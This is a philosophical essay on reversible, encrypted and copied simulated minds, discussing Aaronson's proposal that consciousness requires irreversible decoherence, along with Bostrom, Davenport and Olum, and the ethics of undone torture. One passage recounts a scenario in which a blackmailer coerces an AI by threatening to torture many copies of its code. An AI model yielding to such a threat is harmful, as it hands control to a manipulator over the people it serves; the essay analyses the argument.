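Steane discusses experience itself only briefly. All the experiences people have had so far almost certainly involved irreversible processes, so his definition of an observation covers them. If someone completely reversed an experience, however, no physical evidence of it would remain, and Steane asks who could then be said to have had it. Such reversals might have happened to all of us many times without influencing who we are now. It is debatable whether it would be true to say afterwards that a person had the experience, so he stays agnostic about whether consciousness requires irreversibility.

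His puzzle is about the person who exists after the reversal. One could agree that she has no claim to the lost hour and still think that somebody had an experience before the reversal began. After step 4 of Deutsch's experiment, the mind on the computer has no memory of the qubit, but according to the note, a mind saw a definite value. It would be odd to call the note false because its writer has forgotten writing it. Steane can answer that the machine only printed the note, but then he is no longer agnostic about the machine.

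### A thousand boxes and ten computers

In Davenport and Olum's boxes, it matters whether a reversed mind had experiences, because the people inside have to estimate where they are.

Each box contains a plate with two slits and a screen. An electron that goes through the lower slit travels straight on, while one that goes through the upper slit starts a reversible computer. The computer simulates a thinking brain, runs backward to its starting state and releases the electron in the state in which it arrived. A delay on the lower path makes both routes take equally long. An interference pattern on the screen then confirms that the computer left no record. Davenport and Olum note that it would normally be meaningless to ask whether the computation took place, just as it is meaningless to ask which slit the electron went through.

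They then add the ten ordinary computers and ask you to imagine that tonight, while you sleep, someone copies your brain into all 1,010 machines and destroys your body. When you wake up, you want to know which kind of machine you are in, and the answer depends on how you count the boxes.

| How the boxes count | Thinkers in the boxes | Odds that you are in a box |
|---|---|---|
| Every box counts once | 1,000 | 100 to 1 |
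| Every box counts half, because the electron takes the upper slit with probability ½ | 500 | 50 to 1 |
| The forward and backward runs both count in every box | 2,000 | 200 to 1 |
| No box counts | 0 | You are certainly in an ordinary computer |

Davenport and Olum discuss counting the backward run as well. They describe it as a thinker for whom time is reversed, and who would therefore be wrong about the direction of time in the outside world.

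Two reasons not to count the boxes are that no examiner could ever question the brains inside and that their thoughts never affect anything. But Davenport and Olum point out that both also apply to an ordinary person in a perfectly sealed box. If somebody sealed you in one without your knowledge, it would be strange to conclude that you no longer counted.

Davenport and Olum first object that leaving out the reversed brains would make the reality of a thought depend on later events. The technicians could stop some of the computers at the turning point and open those boxes. The brains in them would then leave permanent records and would presumably count, even though they had done exactly what the others did until then. Davenport and Olum add that this may be no worse than what physicists already accept about an electron, whose spin may have no definite direction until someone measures it.

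The comparison with spin doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the technicians toss a fair coin for each box at the turning point and open the box only if it lands heads. If unopened boxes don't count, then before the toss you can reason that because you are thinking, your coin will land heads if you are in a box. You would know the result of a fair toss in advance merely because you exist. Nothing similar follows from the electron's lack of a definite spin, since an electron doesn't reason about what will happen to it.

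The second objection is that not counting the boxes denies the existence of someone who is thinking. René Descartes argued that he couldn't be wrong about his own existence, because he had to exist to doubt it. A simulated Descartes in a box could go through the same argument, and anyone who excludes him has to say he is mistaken. This won't persuade people who deny that the simulation thinks, since they can say there is nobody in the box to be mistaken. But they can't safely use Descartes's argument to conclude that they aren't in a box themselves, because if all 1,010 computers go through the steps "I think, so I am not in a box", the conclusion is false in 1,000 of them.

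### The Vaidman brain

In the boxes, the brain runs in one of two equally weighted paths. Aaronson described a way to get an answer from a simulated brain while hardly running it. He based it on a puzzle by the physicists Avshalom Elitzur and Lev Vaidman about finding out whether a package contains a bomb that explodes at the slightest touch.

In Aaronson's version, the technicians want to ask a simulated woman a yes-or-no question. The computer runs her brain and asks her if a control qubit is 1, and leaves her brain alone if it is 0. The qubit starts at 0, and the technicians begin each round by shifting an amplitude of ε = 0.01 from 0 towards 1. If she would answer "no", the computer undoes her run and leaves no trace. If she would answer "yes", a detector clicks.

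When her answer is "no", nothing records whether the computer ran her, so the small amplitudes add up from round to round. After 100 rounds, the amplitude for 1 is about 0.84, so the technicians have a 71 percent chance of finding the control qubit at 1. After 157 rounds, they are almost certain to find it at 1.

When her answer is "yes", the detector prevents this. Its chance of clicking in any round is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If it doesn't click, the computer didn't run her, and the amplitude for 1 goes back to zero. Over 100 rounds, the chance of a click is about 1 in 100. In the other 99 percent of cases, the technicians find the control qubit at 0. To be nearly sure that this means "yes", they need the full 157 rounds, which raises the chance of having run her to about 1.6 percent. They can make that chance as small as they like by using a smaller ε and more rounds.

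Physicists call this counterfactual computation. In 2001, Graeme Mitchison and Richard Jozsa proved that in any procedure, the probability of learning a "yes" without running the computer and the probability of learning a "no" without running it add up to at most 1. Aaronson's method makes the first probability close to 1, so the second must be close to 0, and if the woman would answer "no", the computer runs and reverses her again and again. The limit also means that the technicians couldn't get a long essay from her one bit at a time while hardly running her, because about half the bits would be "no".

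Even so, a single "yes" seems to come from a brain that did nothing, which challenges Taylor's principle that you can't get something from nothing. But the brain has to be there and in working order. If the technicians took it out of the computer, the detector would never click, the amplitudes would build up, and the control qubit would end at 1 instead of 0. In the Vaidman brain, what the woman would have said has a measurable effect, whereas Olympia's spare machinery makes no difference to what happens when it isn't used.

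It doesn't follow that she is conscious while the computer isn't running her. A woman in dreamless sleep would also answer "yes" if somebody woke her, but her ability to answer isn't an experience. The functionalist's counterfactual test applies only to a system that is actually going through the states of a brain.

Aaronson asked whether the woman is conscious only in the small part of the superposition where the computer runs her, or whether the whole system is conscious. In a single-world theory, the first answer means a 99 percent chance that nobody had any experience. In the many-worlds interpretation, it means that she answers the question in 100 branches, each with a weight of 1 in 10,000. The small weight wouldn't make her thoughts faint, because her simulated neurons fire just as they would in an ordinary run, but it would affect how likely you should think you are to be her. Aaronson's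 own proposal is that consciousness requires irreversible effects, so neither the Vaidman brain nor the reversed one would be conscious under it.

Suppose each of Davenport and Olum's 1,000 boxes contained a Vaidman brain that would answer "yes" after 100 rounds. If only the active part of each superposition counts, the boxes contain the equivalent of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 thinkers, as many as the ordinary computers, and you are equally likely to be in a box or in an ordinary computer. If the whole of each system counts, the odds are again 100 to 1 that you are in a box.

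## Copied minds, and the proposal that a conscious thing cannot be cloned

Anyone who counts Davenport and Olum's boxes one by one assumes that two brains doing exactly the same thing are two thinkers. Some philosophers deny this. To guard against errors, an engineer might run the plain simulation of the woman's afternoon by the sea on three processors and take a majority vote after every step. If no errors occur, all three processors pass through identical states. When the woman stubs her toe, there may be three pains or only one.

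### One pain or three

In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences "Duplication", and the view that they have only one "Unification". In support of Unification, someone who thinks an experience is a pattern can say that repeating the pattern doesn't add an experience, just as two copies of a novel contain only one story. An analogy for Duplication is that two people with exactly the same headache have two headaches, since treating one person wouldn't relieve the other.

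Bostrom defends Duplication partly by considering a universe so large that every possible experience occurs somewhere. Under Unification, a particular agony exists once, however many brains have it. A doctor who relieved it in one patient would not reduce the number of agonies, because a distant duplicate would still have it. Bostrom thinks this makes Unification hard to believe.

The argument is less decisive than it looks, because infinite cases are a problem for Duplication too. If infinitely many duplicates are in agony, curing one leaves infinitely many in agony. A defender of Duplication can still say that the cured patient had her own pain and that it has stopped. That reply isn't available to a defender of Unification, who may instead argue that the consequence is unwelcome but not contradictory.

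Arnold Zuboff took the other side in *One Self* (1990). He argues that what makes an experience mine is how it is from the inside, not which brain produces it. If two brains have exactly the same experience, nothing in the experience divides it in two. The engineer could still move the rock on one processor and leave the others alone. In the case of identical lives under two keys, that possibility suggested that there were two women. But a defender of Unification can reply that one experience becomes two when the engineer interferes.

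The dispute affects what a copied mind should expect. Aaronson describes a threat popularized by the philosopher Adam Elga. A blackmailer tells an AI that unless it obeys, he will run a thousand copies of its code and torture them all, so it should assume it is almost certainly one of the copies. Under Duplication, the odds that it is a copy are 1,000 to 1. Under Unification, a thousand identical tortures are a single experience, so the odds are arguably even and the blackmailer gains nothing by running more than one copy. He could restore the 1,000 to 1 odds by making each torture slightly different.

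### Circuits that two runs share

Bostrom also considered cases between one experience and two. Suppose the engineer uses only two processors, then removes the second processor's vision circuits and connects it to those of the first. Both runs continue as before, because the missing circuits would have produced the same signals. She does the same with hearing, then memory, until only one processor is left. If there were two experiences at the start and there is one at the end, it seems arbitrary to say that removing any particular circuit ended the second. Bostrom suggests that the number of identical experiences can be a fraction, so there might at some point be one and a half.

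Bostrom separates the quantity of an experience from its quality, so having less of an experience wouldn't mean seeing half a beach or feeling a weaker pain. He applies this distinction to Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time. If only the quantity of experience shrank with each replacement, the person would be right that everything felt the same. The LessWrong commenter who thought that a longer key leaves an encrypted mind with less experience could use the same distinction.

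But the quantity of experience may then depend on features of the hardware that seem irrelevant. Suppose a processor's wires and components are twice as thick as they need to be, and an engineer slides a thin insulating sheet down the middle of each. She now has two processors, with the same metal and total current as before. If there are now two experiences, either the sheet created one without carrying any signal, or the thick processor already had double the experience. Aaronson similarly asked whether living brains, which contain a lot of redundancy, might already be producing several copies of each of us.

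### A brain sent to Mars

In another familiar case, the copy replaces the original. Technicians scan your brain and email the file to Mars, where a machine builds a perfect copy of you. They then painlessly kill the original. Aaronson asked whether you would agree to this, and whether you would insist that the copy be running before the original is killed. If your death and the copy's waking were only a few minutes apart, their order would be as unclear as the moment at which a distant key is destroyed.

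Some people say they wouldn't mind if they had taken family holidays this way since childhood. That shows only that people could get used to the procedure, since every copy would remember enjoying the last trip whether or not the person who set out had survived.

All these cases assume that somebody can copy a mind. Aaronson imagined tiny robots that swarm through your brain and record every connection between neurons while you go about your day. If that weren't detailed enough, they could go inside the neurons. Experiments could show how much detail a copy needs to behave like you, but how much it needs to be you is a philosophical question. Aaronson found the copying puzzles so perplexing that he wondered whether a mind can be copied at all.

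### The proposal

Aaronson suggests that, whatever else consciousness requires, a conscious system must produce irreversible decoherence as an intrinsic part of its operation. It would have to continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into stable, large-scale records that anyone could copy.

In a brain, the fluctuation might be a chance movement that opens a channel in a nerve cell and lets in sodium ions. If this makes the cell fire, and the firing leads a woman to say "gull" instead of "bird", the molecular event has left a record in the air, in her listener's memory and in light travelling into space.

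A Geiger counter also amplifies microscopic events, because it turns the decay of a single atom into a click. To exclude it, Aaronson requires that the system have no "clean digital abstraction layer". By this he means a simplified, large-scale description with three features:

- An outside observer could obtain it without destroying the system.
- It predicts what the system will do extremely well, given its surroundings.
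- Any quantum uncertainty appears in it only as random noise with known statistics.

A Geiger counter has such a layer. A second counter next to an identical source will click at different moments, but with the same statistics. Every existing digital computer has one too. A laptop gives off heat and so leaves irreversible traces, but an engineer can ignore them, because she needs to know only the voltages that stand for 0 and 1 to build a computer that behaves the same way. Aaronson considers it an open question whether brains have such a layer, and admits it is far from obvious that anything lacks one.

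Aaronson had discussed a related difficulty in his 2013 essay, which was mainly about free will. An engineer could connect a predictable program to a gerbil in a box and let the animal's movements influence the program's decisions. The combination would be unpredictable, but it would be absurd to credit the program with free will because of the gerbil. He answers that you can separate the program from the gerbil and study each by itself, but nobody knows whether a brain can be divided in this way.

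The proposal tries only to distinguish conscious systems from unconscious ones, not to explain why anything is conscious. It doesn't imply that the brain is a quantum computer, and Aaronson sees no evidence that the brain processes information non-classically. It also doesn't imply that consciousness causes decoherence, which happens constantly in stars and on uninhabited planets.

Aaronson says he has no convincing argument from first principles for drawing the line there. He recommends it because it would solve so many puzzles at once. The essay likewise claims only that the picture is sensible and that evidence could refute it.

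### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

If a brain's behaviour depended on its exact quantum state, the no-cloning theorem would prevent anyone from making a perfect copy. The theorem holds because quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately. Suppose a machine copies a qubit onto a blank one, so that 0 becomes 00 and 1 becomes 11. If the original is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the machine produces a superposition of 00 and 11, whereas two copies would also include 01 and 10.

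| Values of the two qubits | Amplitude the machine produces | Amplitude for two true copies |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/√2 | ½ |
| 01 | 0 | ½ |
| 10 | 0 | ½ |
| 11 | 1/√2 | ½ |

The machine's qubits always match when measured, whereas two true copies would match only half the time. A machine that copies 0 and 1 correctly must therefore fail on the superposition, and a similar argument rules out any other machine that is supposed to copy every state. In *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, an after-dinner talk to cryptographers, Aaronson asked why our universe should have laws that prevent such copying. He allowed that the theorem might be just a by-product of quantum mechanics.

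Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state to Mars, but it necessarily destroys the original, so two copies never exist. Under Aaronson's proposal, someone who travelled this way would have no more reason to worry about her identity than someone who took a spaceship.

The theorem is relevant to minds only if they rely on the details it prevents anyone from copying. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* points out that whether they do depends on how strongly quantum effects operate in the brain, and that if the mind is mostly classical, a computer could predict most of your decisions. Aaronson's proposal allows very good copies. Replying to a reader of his blog, he guessed that technicians could copy your memory, temper and intellectual abilities, but would miss your consciousness and perhaps microscopic details that might influence some of your future choices in ways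 even your closest friends couldn't predict.

A copy could also be good enough if it only had the same probabilities of behaving in each way as you do, just as one Geiger counter can replace another without clicking at the same moments. To rule this out, outsiders must be unable to work out even the probabilities of what you will do, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Aaronson argues that somebody who knew the complete quantum state of everything that could have influenced your decision could predict and clone you. To prevent this, your brain must amplify microscopic states that nobody has measured or recorded since the very early universe. Aaronson calls these states "freebits" in his 2013 essay. Nobody has shown that brains amplify them, let alone that thought depends on it.

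Our present inability to copy brains is weak evidence for the proposal. A commenter called Avi compared the brain to a program written in an unknown language for an unfamiliar machine that nobody may stop or damage. Copying such a program would be very hard, even though no law of physics would prevent it.

### What the proposal implies for each case

Aaronson applied the proposal to the puzzles that had led him to it.

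| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brain sent to Mars as a file | The copy may be conscious, but you shouldn't expect to wake up as her | Her microscopic state has no direct causal link to yours |
| Three runs with a majority vote | Three minds only if each run has its own irreversible events | Separate events are what make the runs separate |
| Giant table, or people passing slips of paper | Not conscious, unless somebody builds it without an abstraction layer | An observer could copy and predict it |
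| Encrypted brain | The encryption may no longer work | The amplified fluctuations aren't encrypted, so they leak information |
| Reversed brain | Not conscious | Engineers can reverse it only if they shield it from decoherence |
| Vaidman brain | Not conscious | It needs the same shielding |
| Brain formed by a random fluctuation in empty space | Not conscious | It takes no part in the processes that give time a direction |

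The verdict on the Mars copy raises the question of why you survive an ordinary day, since your microscopic state is always changing. Aaronson answers that a single chain of causes connects you to your earlier self. You also can't meet that earlier self, and no scientist can experiment on one self and apply the results to the other.

If each of the three runs amplified its own fluctuations, the three women would soon do different things, and the engineer could no longer correct errors by outvoting one of them. If the runs stayed identical because they amplified nothing, the proposal implies that there would be no experience, so Bostrom's question wouldn't arise.

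An ordinary computer running the encrypted program leaves irreversible traces, but the proposal still excludes it because its abstraction layer makes it as easy to copy as any other computer. Aaronson's remark about leaks concerns a different machine, an encrypted one that amplifies fluctuations. Its engineer might try to encrypt each fluctuation as it arrived, just as a stranger could encrypt his voice for the woman to hear. But the fluctuation would already have left a readable trace, and the program would treat it as data from outside. The fluctuations would then play the same role as the gerbil, and the machine would still have a clean abstraction layer.

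By the same test, the plain simulation that the puzzles start from isn't conscious either. Aaronson drew this conclusion for any fully classical process that outsiders could copy and predict extremely accurately without damaging it much. His proposal therefore gives no special reason to deny consciousness to an encrypted or reversed mind. Like Searle's view, it contradicts his colleagues' assumption that the simulated mind is conscious, but it is based on a physical difference that scientists could look for.

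### A photon, a mirror and a universe that repeats

A reader of Aaronson's blog, who signed as wolfgang, soon tested the requirement of irreversibility by imagining a large quantum computer that thinks without leaving a trace, and so isn't conscious under that requirement. It would be strange, wolfgang argued, if a single photon escaping into space then made the computer conscious. Aaronson replied that decoherence is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and that one photon carries away too little information to matter.

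This raises the question of how many photons would be enough. The proposal already requires the amplification to be part of how the system works. Photons that merely leak out of a computer contribute nothing to its thinking, so even a million of them would make no more difference than a laptop's heat. This answers the question better than the suggestion of another reader, Daniel Freeman, who preferred to treat the proposal as a scale of consciousness without a sharp boundary. Aaronson called Freeman's reaction very fair.

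In Wolfgang's next, harder case, there is a mirror at the end of the photons' path, and a radioactive source determines its position. Half the time the photons return to the computer, which becomes fully reversible again, and half the time they escape for good. If consciousness depended on their actual escape, the computer would be conscious half the time, and whether it was conscious would depend on a distant event that happened after it had finished computing.

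Aaronson called this a superb question and rejected that result. He said that if someone could have restored the computer's earlier state, this is a clue that it wasn't conscious, even if nobody restored it. The answer also deals with the coin that the woman's technicians toss at one o'clock, because the verdict now depends on what somebody could do, however the coin lands. By this standard, if aliens were able to seal off the earth and reverse everything on it, humans would never have been conscious, even if the aliens never did it.

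Aaronson accepted this implication but preferred to state it the other way round. Since we are conscious, his proposal would be refuted if aliens turned out to be able to do this without cutting up our brains. He expected real mirrors to disintegrate or leak long before everything returned to its earlier state, and he invited readers to check this by calculation.

Aaronson gave a slightly different answer in 2016, when discussing Wigner's friend. He said that a person in a reversible superposition wouldn't be conscious, "at least while the experiment was underway". That wording allows someone to be conscious before the experiment and lose consciousness during it. His reply about the mirror doesn't, because on that view anyone who could be put through such an experiment would never have been conscious.

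If everything in a universe eventually returned to an earlier state, all decoherence there would be reversible. In anti-de Sitter space, a kind of space that physicists study, the boundary reflects light back. Records could spread and come together again infinitely often, so the proposal would imply that nothing there was conscious. Aaronson replies that our universe doesn't appear to be like this. Astronomers have had evidence since 1998 that its expansion is speeding up. As far as anyone knows, most photons now leaving the earth will cross a horizon, after which nobody could ever retrieve them.

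If cosmologists discovered that this was wrong, Aaronson would give up the proposal rather than conclude that none of us had ever been conscious, which he calls stupid. A quantum physicist might object even without such a discovery, because Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind argued in 2002 that, under certain assumptions about gravity, the region inside such a horizon has only finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself. If they are right, an accelerating universe doesn't guarantee irreversibility either.

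Another reader, francis, pointed out that quantum theory by itself contains no irreversible decoherence. Decoherence looks irreversible in a laboratory only because we lack control over the surroundings. Aaronson agreed, and said that this was why he had turned to cosmology. But it is odd for a toothache to depend on the expansion of the universe, since a later reversal of that expansion would change nothing in the sufferer's brain over the next minute.

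The proposal could mean waiting billions of years to learn whether something was conscious. Aaronson conceded in 2016 that this would be fatal if physicists had to know who was conscious to answer any ordinary physical question, but they don't. His reply about the mirror offers a better defence. If consciousness depends on whether anyone could bring the records back, we need to know what the laws of physics allow, rather than wait to see what happens.

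Some people at the IBM workshop said they would accept the proposal if it were relative to an observer. Aliens simulating our universe could copy and rewind us, so they shouldn't regard us as conscious, but we should still regard one another as conscious. Aaronson was happy with this version. It implies that the woman by the sea isn't conscious for the technicians but is for another simulated person on the beach. That may be a sensible rule for deciding whom to treat as conscious, but it doesn't settle whether her toe hurts.

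### What a copyable mind would say about itself

A perfect simulation of a person who was interested in consciousness would insist that it was conscious. A commenter called N objected that the person's own reasons for saying so would then have nothing to do with whether she was conscious, the same difficulty that Twin Tononi creates for integrated information theory. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, replied that if someone used smoke machines to imitate a burning building, the fire brigade would still come, but this wouldn't show that real smoke has nothing to do with fire.

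The analogy works if consciousness helps to cause what people say about it. But Aaronson presumes that consciousness plays no causal role in the fundamental laws of physics, and he expects the simulation to talk about its experiences as eloquently as the original. He replied that once we saw a second copy give exactly the same answers, we would come to regard the simulation as no more conscious than a book, which can also contain talk about consciousness.

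Dan Haffey didn't find the comparison with a book convincing, because a book has nothing like the neural structure that makes a person talk about consciousness. He suggested simulating the whole development of one or more brains in surroundings with as few references to consciousness as possible. If the simulated people came up with the idea of subjective experience by themselves, he would take this as strong evidence that they meant the same thing by it as we do.

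Aaronson proposed running the experiment in two versions. In one, the simulated people believe they have ordinary brains. In the other, they know they are programs and can experiment with copying themselves and one another. He described three possible results:

- Neither group ever becomes interested in the problem of consciousness. This would suggest that whatever makes us hard to copy also makes us talk about our experiences.
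- Both groups say the same range of things that people say. Aaronson conceded that this would severely weaken the idea that anything fundamental separates us from them.
- The first group writes books about consciousness much like ours, but the second comes to very different opinions. He thought this the most likely result.

The third result would show how people react to discovering that they can be copied, but not that the discovery had made them right. If the first group later learned the truth and changed its mind, that wouldn't affect whether its earlier pains had been real.

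### Whether the proposal only renames the cases

The encrypted, reversed and repeated minds are troubling because someone can copy, rewind or hide them. A critic could say that Aaronson has grouped these features under the name "abstraction layer" and declared that anything with such a layer isn't conscious. Since he argues for the proposal because it removes these puzzles, he can't also count removing them as independent support.

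Aaronson gives several reasons to think there is more to it. He wanted a principled way to exclude cases such as the giant table, so that nobody could deny consciousness to a being merely for looking different. He also notes that most people already require a conscious mind to exist physically. The digits of π presumably contain a description of your life somewhere, but hardly anyone thinks this description is conscious, because nothing is running it. Every mind we know of both exists physically and takes part in irreversible processes, so Aaronson asks why we should require the first and not the second. But every mind we know of is also made of living cells, and he doesn't accept that as a reason to require them.

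In a further reply, he suggested that questions about which beings are conscious may be more about what we should value than about the state of the world. Copying and restoring a program changes what it means to harm it, so the difference between brains and computers is at least morally relevant. David C, a commenter on the post, largely agreed but couldn't apply this to himself. Whether he was conscious seemed to him a question of fact with an obvious answer, and he rejected any account on which he might not be.

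The best reply to the charge of renaming is that the proposal could turn out to be false. If tiny robots could copy brains, and the copies could be used to predict what the originals do, apart from differences due to quantum chance, Aaronson would consider the proposal wrong and computationalism vindicated. He again contrasted people with AI in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he published in 2024, noting that people can copy and rewind an AI but can't do this to one another.

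Successfully copying a conscious brain would refute the proposal, but failing to copy one wouldn't confirm it. Failure would show that brains have a property that digital simulations lack. Computational functionalists could accept this but deny that the property has anything to do with experience, as they already do with the wetness of brains.

### Other arguments that minds can't be copied

Andrew Knight presents a similar conclusion as a proof. In *Refuting Strong AI* (2019), he argues that a conscious being can't experience more than one stream of consciousness from a given conscious state. If technicians could copy that state or reset someone to it, she could continue from it in two different ways. He concludes that neither copying nor resetting is possible, and that a computer can't create consciousness, because a program can always be run again from the same state. In *Killing Science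 Fiction*, from about the same time, he argues that each conscious state uniquely determines its history from an earlier one.

Knight assumes only that consciousness depends on a physical state, and appeals to special relativity, among other things. But someone who believes a conscious mind can be copied can accept that nobody experiences two streams of consciousness, and say that copying produces two people who remember the same past and have one stream each. To refute her, Knight would have to show that both copies must be the same subject. Having the same starting state isn't enough to make them the same subject, just as developing from the same egg doesn't make identical twins one person.

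In the comments on Aaronson's talk, John Eastmond imagined a conscious computer that repeats the same experience forever, while a counter goes up by one on each round. Whenever the computer wakes, it could ask what number the counter shows. If every number is equally likely, each has a probability of zero, yet the counter must show some number. Eastmond concluded that the computer never wakes. When another commenter objected that the counter would need infinite memory, he switched to a quantum computer that runs forward and backward forever and asks what time it is.

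Aaronson answered that the same reasoning would apply to ordinary brains. If the universe contained infinitely many brains and someone numbered them, no brain could consider every number equally likely to be its own, but this wouldn't make brains unconscious. The computer could also give earlier rounds higher probabilities instead of considering every round equally likely, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

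Johannes Kleiner argues in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) that computational functionalists should give up the idea that a mind can move between machines. He concludes that if consciousness is a computation, it must be what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls a mortal computation, not a Turing computation, which any general-purpose computer can perform. Hinton had in mind a network that learns to use the quirks of its own electronic parts. Another machine has different quirks, so the first machine's settings would be of little use on it, and what the network has learned is lost when its hardware fails.

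On Kleiner's view, neither the encrypted simulation nor the reversed one is conscious, because both run on general-purpose computers. A functionalist might answer that a large enough digital computer could simulate the network's parts and their quirks. Kleiner then has to say that this simulation isn't performing the same computation, even though it goes through corresponding steps.

Hinton's kind of machine needn't meet Aaronson's requirement. Its quirks may be hard to measure, but if they are ordinary facts about resistances and voltages, no law of physics prevents an engineer from recording them and building a near-perfect duplicate. Aaronson does think some artificial minds could meet his requirement. He imagines computers so sensitive to microscopic accidents that nobody could predict one, even statistically, without taking it apart. He compares them to "fancy artisanal furniture", since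 a factory couldn't turn out identical ones.

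## Undone torture and suffering that nobody can check

If a mind has to leave irreversible marks on the world to be conscious, it would be fine to kill or torture a simulated woman who leaves none, even if she begged for her life. Aaronson raised this objection to his own proposal. In reply, he asked what it would mean to "kill" a system that does nothing irreversible. An operator could restore the woman from a backup or, on a quantum computer, reverse the operation that killed her. Aaronson concluded that our acts have irreversible moral consequences only when we do them to irreversible systems.

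This reply works better for killing than for torture. Death is bad for someone mainly because she loses the rest of her life, and an operator who restores her gives it back. But pain is bad while it is felt, so a toothache that stops at noon was still bad at eleven. Aaronson's proposal implies that the woman isn't conscious, and therefore that nobody can hurt her. But anyone who rejects the proposal has no reason to be reassured by the backup.

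### A cat that can come back to life

Aaronson made a similar point about Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a cat sits in a sealed box with a device that releases poison if a radioactive atom decays. If quantum theory applies to the whole box, the cat ends up in a superposition of alive and dead. Aaronson claims that the experiment involves no cruelty. To prove that the cat was in a superposition, an experimenter must be able to distinguish the state "alive plus dead" from "alive minus dead", which differ only in the sign of one amplitude. Aaronson argues that anyone with that much control over the cat could also bring a dead cat back to life, and that we don't normally call something death if we can reverse it so easily.

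Aaronson, Atia and Susskind (2020), in *On the Hardness of Detecting Macroscopic Superpositions*, turned this argument into a theorem. Suppose a quantum computer can perform the test, setting a marker qubit to 0 for "alive plus dead" and to 1 for "alive minus dead". A dead cat is a superposition of these two states with opposite signs, so the experimenter can revive it in three steps:

1. She runs the test on the dead cat without reading the marker, which goes into a superposition of 0 and 1 with opposite signs.
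2. She flips the sign of the part in which the marker is 1, so that the signs match.
3. She runs the test backward, and the two parts combine into a living cat.

The procedure takes only two runs of the test, one of them backward, and one extra gate, so detecting the superposition is about as hard as reviving a dead cat. If the test were unreliable, reporting "plus" 75 percent of the time for the plus state and 25 percent of the time for the minus state, the same steps would still revive the cat with a probability of at least 1 in 4. Steane also notes that the apparatus could revive a dead cat, to illustrate how hard it would be to build.

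The theorem concerns life and death, not what the cat feels. A poisoned cat might choke before it dies, and being able to revive it wouldn't make the choking painless. If the experimenters can revive the cat but leave it dead, it still loses the rest of its life. Aaronson can answer that a cat under such complete control was never conscious, but that answer relies on his proposal, not on the theorem. Since nobody can perform the test today, a real cat put in the box would die half the time, and an ethics board would be right to refuse the experiment.

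### An atrocity without a trace

Members of Aaronson's audience went on to discuss whether an atrocity such as the Holocaust would never have happened if someone destroyed every record of it in the physical world. Many were surprised that he accepted this. He stressed that erasing every record would take far more than burning books and silencing witnesses, because the air, the soil and the light travelling away from the earth would still carry evidence. Removing that evidence would mean running history backward in the region around the earth. He added that nobody has experienced such "unhappening" outside certain quantum interference experiments.

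This is hard to reconcile with Aaronson's later reply about aliens who could reverse everything on Earth. He said that they would refute his proposal, because we are conscious. The victims of an atrocity were conscious too, so if somebody reversed the atrocity, he should conclude that his proposal was mistaken, not that the victims never suffered.

### Three meanings of "undone"

Someone who says that the technicians have undone the woman's hour of pain could mean any of three things.

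| Claim | Was she in pain at 12:30? | Did anything bad happen that still counts? | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pain never occurred | No | No | Reversible minds aren't conscious, or later events settle earlier facts |
| The reversal cancelled the pain | Yes | No | Something in the second hour makes up for the first |
| The pain occurred and left no trace | Yes | Yes | Pain is bad while someone feels it, whatever follows |

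The technicians' coin toss at one o'clock makes it hard to claim that the pain never occurred. A commenter on the LessWrong link post used a similar coin toss to argue that what a computer later does to a simulated woman, Alice, can't determine whether she is conscious. The commenter agreed with Aaronson that consciousness is connected to the direction of time, but thought it was enough for Alice's thinking to give off waste heat into a simulated room, even if the computer later reverses her and the room together. This view keeps much of Aaronson's motivation and still counts her pain as having occurred.

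The equation U⁻¹U = I describes the state of the machine, not the woman's welfare, so it doesn't show that the reversal cancels her pain, though it explains why that idea is appealing. The second hour could make up for her pain only if it contained something good for her, and we have no reason to think it does. Even if being "untortured" felt blissful, she would have had an hour of agony and an hour of bliss, which isn't the same as an uneventful afternoon. The reversal does remove the injuries, nightmares and fear that would have followed. These are a large part of what makes torture so terrible, so removing them is a real benefit, but it doesn't lessen her pain at 12:30.

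That leaves the view that she suffered and no trace remains. If a surgeon offered a drug that paralysed patients and later wiped their memory of the operation, but didn't relieve pain, most people would insist on an anaesthetic. Shanahan likewise expects people to refuse $10,000 for a torture that they won't remember. The operation leaves physical traces, such as light escaping from the operating theatre, and a perfect reversal doesn't, but those traces aren't why people would refuse the drug.

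In a comment on Aaronson's talk, Daniel Freeman imagined a reversible simulation of two copies of himself in conversation, and couldn't see how a copy's experience would differ from his own. He also agreed with Aaronson about the ethics, and thought that running a reversible simulation of torture would be no worse than writing down its starting conditions. But if a copy would experience the conversation as Freeman would, a tortured copy should suffer too. The written starting conditions may determine everything that would happen, but nobody feels any of it until a computer runs the simulation, unless we also accept that dust can contain minds.

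The reversal can be a further wrong, because it takes away the woman's knowledge of what the technicians did to her and any evidence she could have used to accuse them.

### Whether the backward half doubles the harm

If being in the same brain states is enough for pain, the woman suffers for two hours. She also suffers for two hours if her memories give the second hour its usual felt order. If only the forward half runs her brain, she suffers for one hour, and whatever the backward half contains is probably not pain. Someone who accepts Unification, the view that identical experiences are a single experience, could also count one hour while believing both halves are conscious.

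A technician who doesn't know which of these is right shouldn't treat the reversal as harmless. If he thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that the second hour hurts as much as the first, reversing the simulation adds an expected 15 minutes of pain. He can avoid that risk by restoring a backup instead, unless he needs to remove every physical trace, as in an interference experiment. In that case, he has a stronger reason not to simulate the pain at all.

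Aaronson suggested that someone who had undone a killing on a quantum computer could repeat the killing and undo it again "for good measure". Repeating an hour of torture would add at least another hour of pain if forward runs produce experience and identical experiences add up.

Bennett's checkpoint method has the same effect on a larger scale. With eight stretches, as in the mathematician's case, the runs add up to six and three-quarter hours of forward simulation and just as much backward. Pain in the first stretch would occur 16 times going forward, but pain in the last stretch only twice. An engineer could therefore change the amount of suffering severalfold just by moving a checkpoint, without changing the woman's life as she would describe it.

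### Deciding for someone nobody can ask

In the reversed simulation, the technicians at least know that they simulated torture. But if a stranger finds the computer that runs the encrypted woman after her key is lost, he can't decode the simulation to find out whether she is enjoying the sea or in agony. She may be doing either.

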